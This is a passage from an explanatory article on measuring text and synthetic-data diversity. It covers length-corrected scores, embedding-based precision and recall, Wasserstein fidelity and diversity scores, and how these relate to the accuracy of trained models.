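The articles appear more repetitive than the human summaries at full length, but less repetitive at equal lengths. The gap between StableLM and GPT-4 shrinks from 0.35 to 0.13, so the difference in length accounted for most of it. FlanT5 replaces StableLM as the most repetitive source because its short summaries had made it look less repetitive than it was.

Cutting texts hides any repetition near the end, and adding a new system can mean cutting and scoring everything again. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* therefore advises researchers to report length next to every diversity score. If the lengths differ, a finding that the shorter text is less varied is still fairly safe, because the bias makes shorter texts look more varied. Comparisons are also safe when lengths match. For example, stories that people wrote alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT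 averaged between 370 and 375 words. The compression ratio rose from 2.90 for people writing alone to 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with InstructGPT, a loss of variety that length can't explain.

### A penalty for missing the target length

Deshpande and colleagues correct the type/token ratio with a target length. If a text has $L$ words, of which $D$ are different, and the target is $T$ words, then

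$$\text{adjusted ratio} = \frac{D}{L + |L - T|}$$

Here are three invented scripts, with a target of 400 words:

| Words | Different words | Type/token ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 260 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The ordinary ratio favors the shortest script, while the adjusted one favors the script of the right length. For scripts shorter than the target, the adjusted ratio's denominator is $T$, because $L + (T - L) = T$. The score is then the number of different words divided by a constant, so longer texts usually score higher because they nearly always have more different words. A dull 400-word script with only 140 different words would score 0.35, higher than the varied 200-word script.

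The same effect appears in more than 20 million words of video scripts that Deshpande and colleagues generated with instruction-tuned models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families. Each model answered 12,000 prompts, which combined 120 topics with ten styles and ten sets of formatting instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the adjusted ratio and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400. The score was almost uncorrelated with length only when the target suited the lengths the model already produced.

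They also took groups of ten scripts on the same topic, picked the most diverse script according to each score, and recorded how often it came from the shortest quarter of the group:

| Model | Compression ratio | Moving-average type/token ratio | Adjusted ratio, target 200 | Adjusted ratio, target 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 67% | 38% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 20% | 65% | 0.6% |
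| Phi-3-medium | 44% | 43% | 90% | 21% |

The adjusted ratio picks a short script 0.6% of the time, whereas a score unrelated to length would pick one between 25% and 30% of the time. Picking so few short scripts is useful to a developer who wants training examples of about 400 words, but it means that the score measures length as well as variety.

For such a developer, the adjusted ratio worked well. The ten scripts it ranked highest overlapped less with one another than those chosen by the other two scores in 14 of 16 comparisons, even though most comparisons used length filters to help the other scores. For n-gram variety among scripts of 350 to 450 words, its selection scored 3.65 and the moving-average ratio's scored 3.66. Deshpande and colleagues evaluated the variety of the selected scripts, not the accuracy of a model trained on them. The adjusted ratio is also calculated for one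 script at a time, so a thousand copies of a varied script would all pass.

*Diverse, not Short* (2025) needs no target because it ranks each text only against others with the same number of words. The ranks are based on 800,000 stories written by two models. The method works with any diversity score, including ones that favor longer text, but a rank compares a story only with what those two models write.

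### Length-corrected distinct-n

Liu and colleagues correct distinct-n by changing its denominator. For single tokens, they divide the number of different tokens, $N$, by the average number that a random draw of the same size would contain:

$$\text{corrected distinct-1} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

$C$ is the total number of tokens and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Each draw misses a particular token with probability $(V-1)/V$, so the bracketed term is the probability that the token appears at least once in $C$ draws.

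With a vocabulary of ten equally likely words, five draws contain 4.1 different words on average and 20 draws contain 8.8. Although both texts come from the same source, ordinary distinct-1 would be 0.82 for the short one and 0.44 for the long one, while the corrected score would be 1 for both.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction on ten conversation systems. On one dataset, two systems had the same distinct-1, but their replies averaged 9.9 and 8.7 words. The system with longer replies had the higher corrected score, and human raters also rated it higher. The correction raised the score's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on that dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. These gains are imprecise because only ten systems were tested.

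The formula treats all tokens as equally likely, whereas real text repeats words such as "the" long before it has used the whole vocabulary. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, the denominator for a 400-token text is 397, so the correction changes the score by less than 1%. The correction has a large effect only on big pools of text, such as the sets of 2,000 sentences they used to check that the score stayed stable. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as length-independent even when calculated for one text, but the formula doesn't support that claim. For longer n-grams, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) replaces $V$ with $V^n$. For word pairs, that would be more than 900 million, and the correction would have almost no effect.

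On Twitter data, the corrected score still fell as texts got longer, even with large pools. Liu and colleagues suspect that Twitter's length limit leads people to pack more into short messages.

### Precision and recall for text

A score that compares texts of different lengths fairly doesn't show whether a dataset covers the right material. A set of math problems about shopping can have a rich vocabulary and still leave out speed and distance. Measuring coverage requires a reference collection to compare the dataset with.

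Le Bronnec and colleagues measure coverage with recall, the share of reference texts within the range of the generated ones, and pair it with precision, which is the reverse. To estimate these ranges, they:

1. compute embeddings for 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 generated texts;
2. draw a ball around each text that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbor in its own collection;
3. treat all the balls of one collection together as its range.

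In a small example, one number describes each text, and each ball reaches only to the nearest neighbor. The reference texts are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generated texts are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All three generated texts lie within the reference range, so precision is 100%. The generated range runs from 0 to 2 and contains three of the six reference texts, so recall is 50%.

Adding a stray output at 6 lowers precision to 75%, as it should. But the new text's nearest neighbor is 4.5 away, so its ball stretches from 1.5 to 10.5 and includes the reference text at 10. Recall rises to 67%, although the generator has written nothing like that text. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports this sensitivity to outliers in image generation. It also reports that the scores can fail to show that two distributions are identical, and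 proposes replacements called density and coverage.

The replacement scores also have problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores, including density and coverage, on simple cases where they knew the right answer. Every score failed many of the tests. The tests used artificial data, not text, so the failure rates may not apply to text, but real collections could combine several of the same problems.

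With those cautions, the results for text are plausible. When Le Bronnec and colleagues had models continue web pages from ten-word openings, instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. Larger models had higher recall. On Wikipedia-style biographies, adding example biographies to the prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' recall, so a developer can recover some coverage without retraining.

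### Splitting one distance into fidelity and diversity

Recall ignores proportions by definition. If 90% of a dataset is about shopping and 10% about speed, while the reference is split evenly, recall can still be 100%. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, July 2026) presents two scores that take proportions into account.

They start from the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one collection of texts into another. If each collection is pictured as piles of earth on a map of embeddings, where similar texts are close together, the work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels.

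Wang and colleagues divide this work into two parts. In the first, each generated text moves to its nearest reference text, and any number of texts may go to the same place. The cost is low if everything in the dataset resembles something in the reference. The full distance also requires every reference text to receive its proper share, and the extra work this takes measures how unevenly the dataset covers the reference. If $W$ is the full distance, $W_{\text{near}}$ the cost of the nearest moves and $\kappa$ the average distance between two reference texts, then

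$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-W_{\text{near}}/\kappa} \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W - W_{\text{near}})/\kappa}$$

Multiplying the two gives $e^{-W/\kappa}$, so together they account for the whole distance. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose that the reference has one text at 0 and another at 10, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 5:

| Generated texts at | $W_{\text{near}}$ | $W$ | Fidelity | Diversity |
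|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| −5 and 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The last two datasets are equally far from the reference, but one repeats itself and the other covers both areas badly.

To check the scores on real text, Wang and colleagues built ten collections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles, each with ten subject categories. Diversity scores rose in all ten collections as they added categories to a dataset, while fidelity scores mostly stayed level. Replacing categories with unrelated ones lowered fidelity, but only by about 0.01 per category. Precision and recall gave similar results on the Wikipedia collections, because the nearest-neighbor method is sensitive to proportions in practice. The new scores are easier to interpret than precision and recall, but this comparison doesn't show that they detect more.

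### The link to trained models' accuracy

Wang and colleagues then ran the outside test on GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school math problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a "seed" problem from the training portion and asked for similar ones. They controlled how varied the problems were by changing the number of seeds while keeping the dataset the same size. Each seed had 999 rewrites when 0.1% of the training problems were used as seeds, and nine when 10% were used. Other OpenAI models wrote the solutions.

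The reference was also synthetic and contained one rewrite of every training problem. If the original problems had been the reference, differences in style between GPT-4.1 and the human authors would have affected the scores.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on each of seven datasets and tested each copy on the original GSM8K test problems. Across the seven datasets, the correlation with accuracy was +0.973 for diversity and −0.670 for fidelity, but the fidelity correlation was not statistically significant.

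The diversity score clearly put the datasets in the right order, but this was unusually easy because the datasets differed mainly in the number of seeds. Any score that rose with the number of seeds would have done well. The reference also covered the same kinds of problems as the test, so matching it was likely to help. With only seven datasets, a correlation of −0.670 is too uncertain to show that fidelity doesn't matter.

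Tests on less uniform data have found weaker links. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) produced examples of unwanted behavior, such as flattery, by altering a model's internal activity as it wrote, then trained detectors on 112 versions of the data. The more successfully the texts showed the intended behavior, the less accurate the detectors tended to be. The usual selection score, a harmonic mean of success and coherence, correlated with accuracy for some behaviors but not others. Adding n-gram diversity to the score raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.43 for flattery, and from about zero to 0.27 for unfaithful answers. No score with a diversity term had a correlation above 0.49.

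The best score also depends on the task and the model. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared diversity scores on 53 instruction datasets. Its own score, NovelSum, tracked the trained models' performance best, but the ranking of data selection methods changed with the base model. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) measures how differently the examples would change a small model's parameters, so it needs no reference collection. On five sets of 10,000 math examples, its score gave consistent results for three trained models.

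Extra variety can be harmful. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) studied chest X-rays, where a clinical expert named the scanner as the main source of diversity. Adding images from another scanner led the classifier to learn a shortcut rather than to diagnose better. Scores that needed no reference correlated little with accuracy, while a distance to reference images correlated better.

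### How much variety a model can pass on

A language model that writes training data can pass on only the variety it produces. Wu and Farnia found that open models produced less varied text than they were trained on, including in continuations of up to 64 tokens. After an eight-token opening, OLMo's training text had an effective number of 576 distinguishable continuations, while OLMo with pure sampling had 541. After a 32-token opening, the gap was smaller (585 and 564), probably because a longer opening leaves fewer reasonable ways to continue, and so fewer for the model to miss.

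Wu and Farnia can recover part of the difference by generating ten continuations per opening and giving more weight to the unusual ones. In a separate test, this raised OLMo's effective number from 366 to 377. The method can't add continuations that the model never wrote. Wu and Farnia didn't train new models on either version, so we don't know how much of the missing variety would have been useful. The original text comes from the web, and some of its variety is presumably junk.

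If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, small losses of diversity could accumulate. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes an experiment in which diversity dropped sharply over ten such rounds. The researchers didn't report the length of the texts in each round, so some of the drop could be due to the texts getting longer.

### Limits of a reference collection

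A dataset that copies the reference exactly gets perfect scores, so researchers need a separate check for copying, such as n-gram novelty. They need it even when the reference is held-out text, because copies of the training data would resemble held-out text as closely as new human writing does.

The scores can also miss errors. Changing one number in a solution makes the answer wrong but probably barely changes the solution's embedding. Wang and colleagues checked that each answer was a positive whole number, which excludes some mistakes but not wrong answers that are also positive whole numbers.

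Precision counts good text outside the reference as a failure. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared creative writing by two models. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. With Mistral as the reference, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. Llama apparently covered a wider range of text, which appears as a lack of diversity in Mistral when Llama is the reference and as a lack of quality in Llama when Mistral is the reference.

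In the GSM8K experiment, the model trained on a synthetic rewrite of every problem was more accurate than the one trained on the original problems. The rewrites would still have scored lower on fidelity to the originals because of a difference in style that did no apparent harm. A sound problem about probability would also lower a dataset's fidelity, because GSM8K problems need only the four basic arithmetic operations, even if the developer wanted a model that could solve both kinds of problem.
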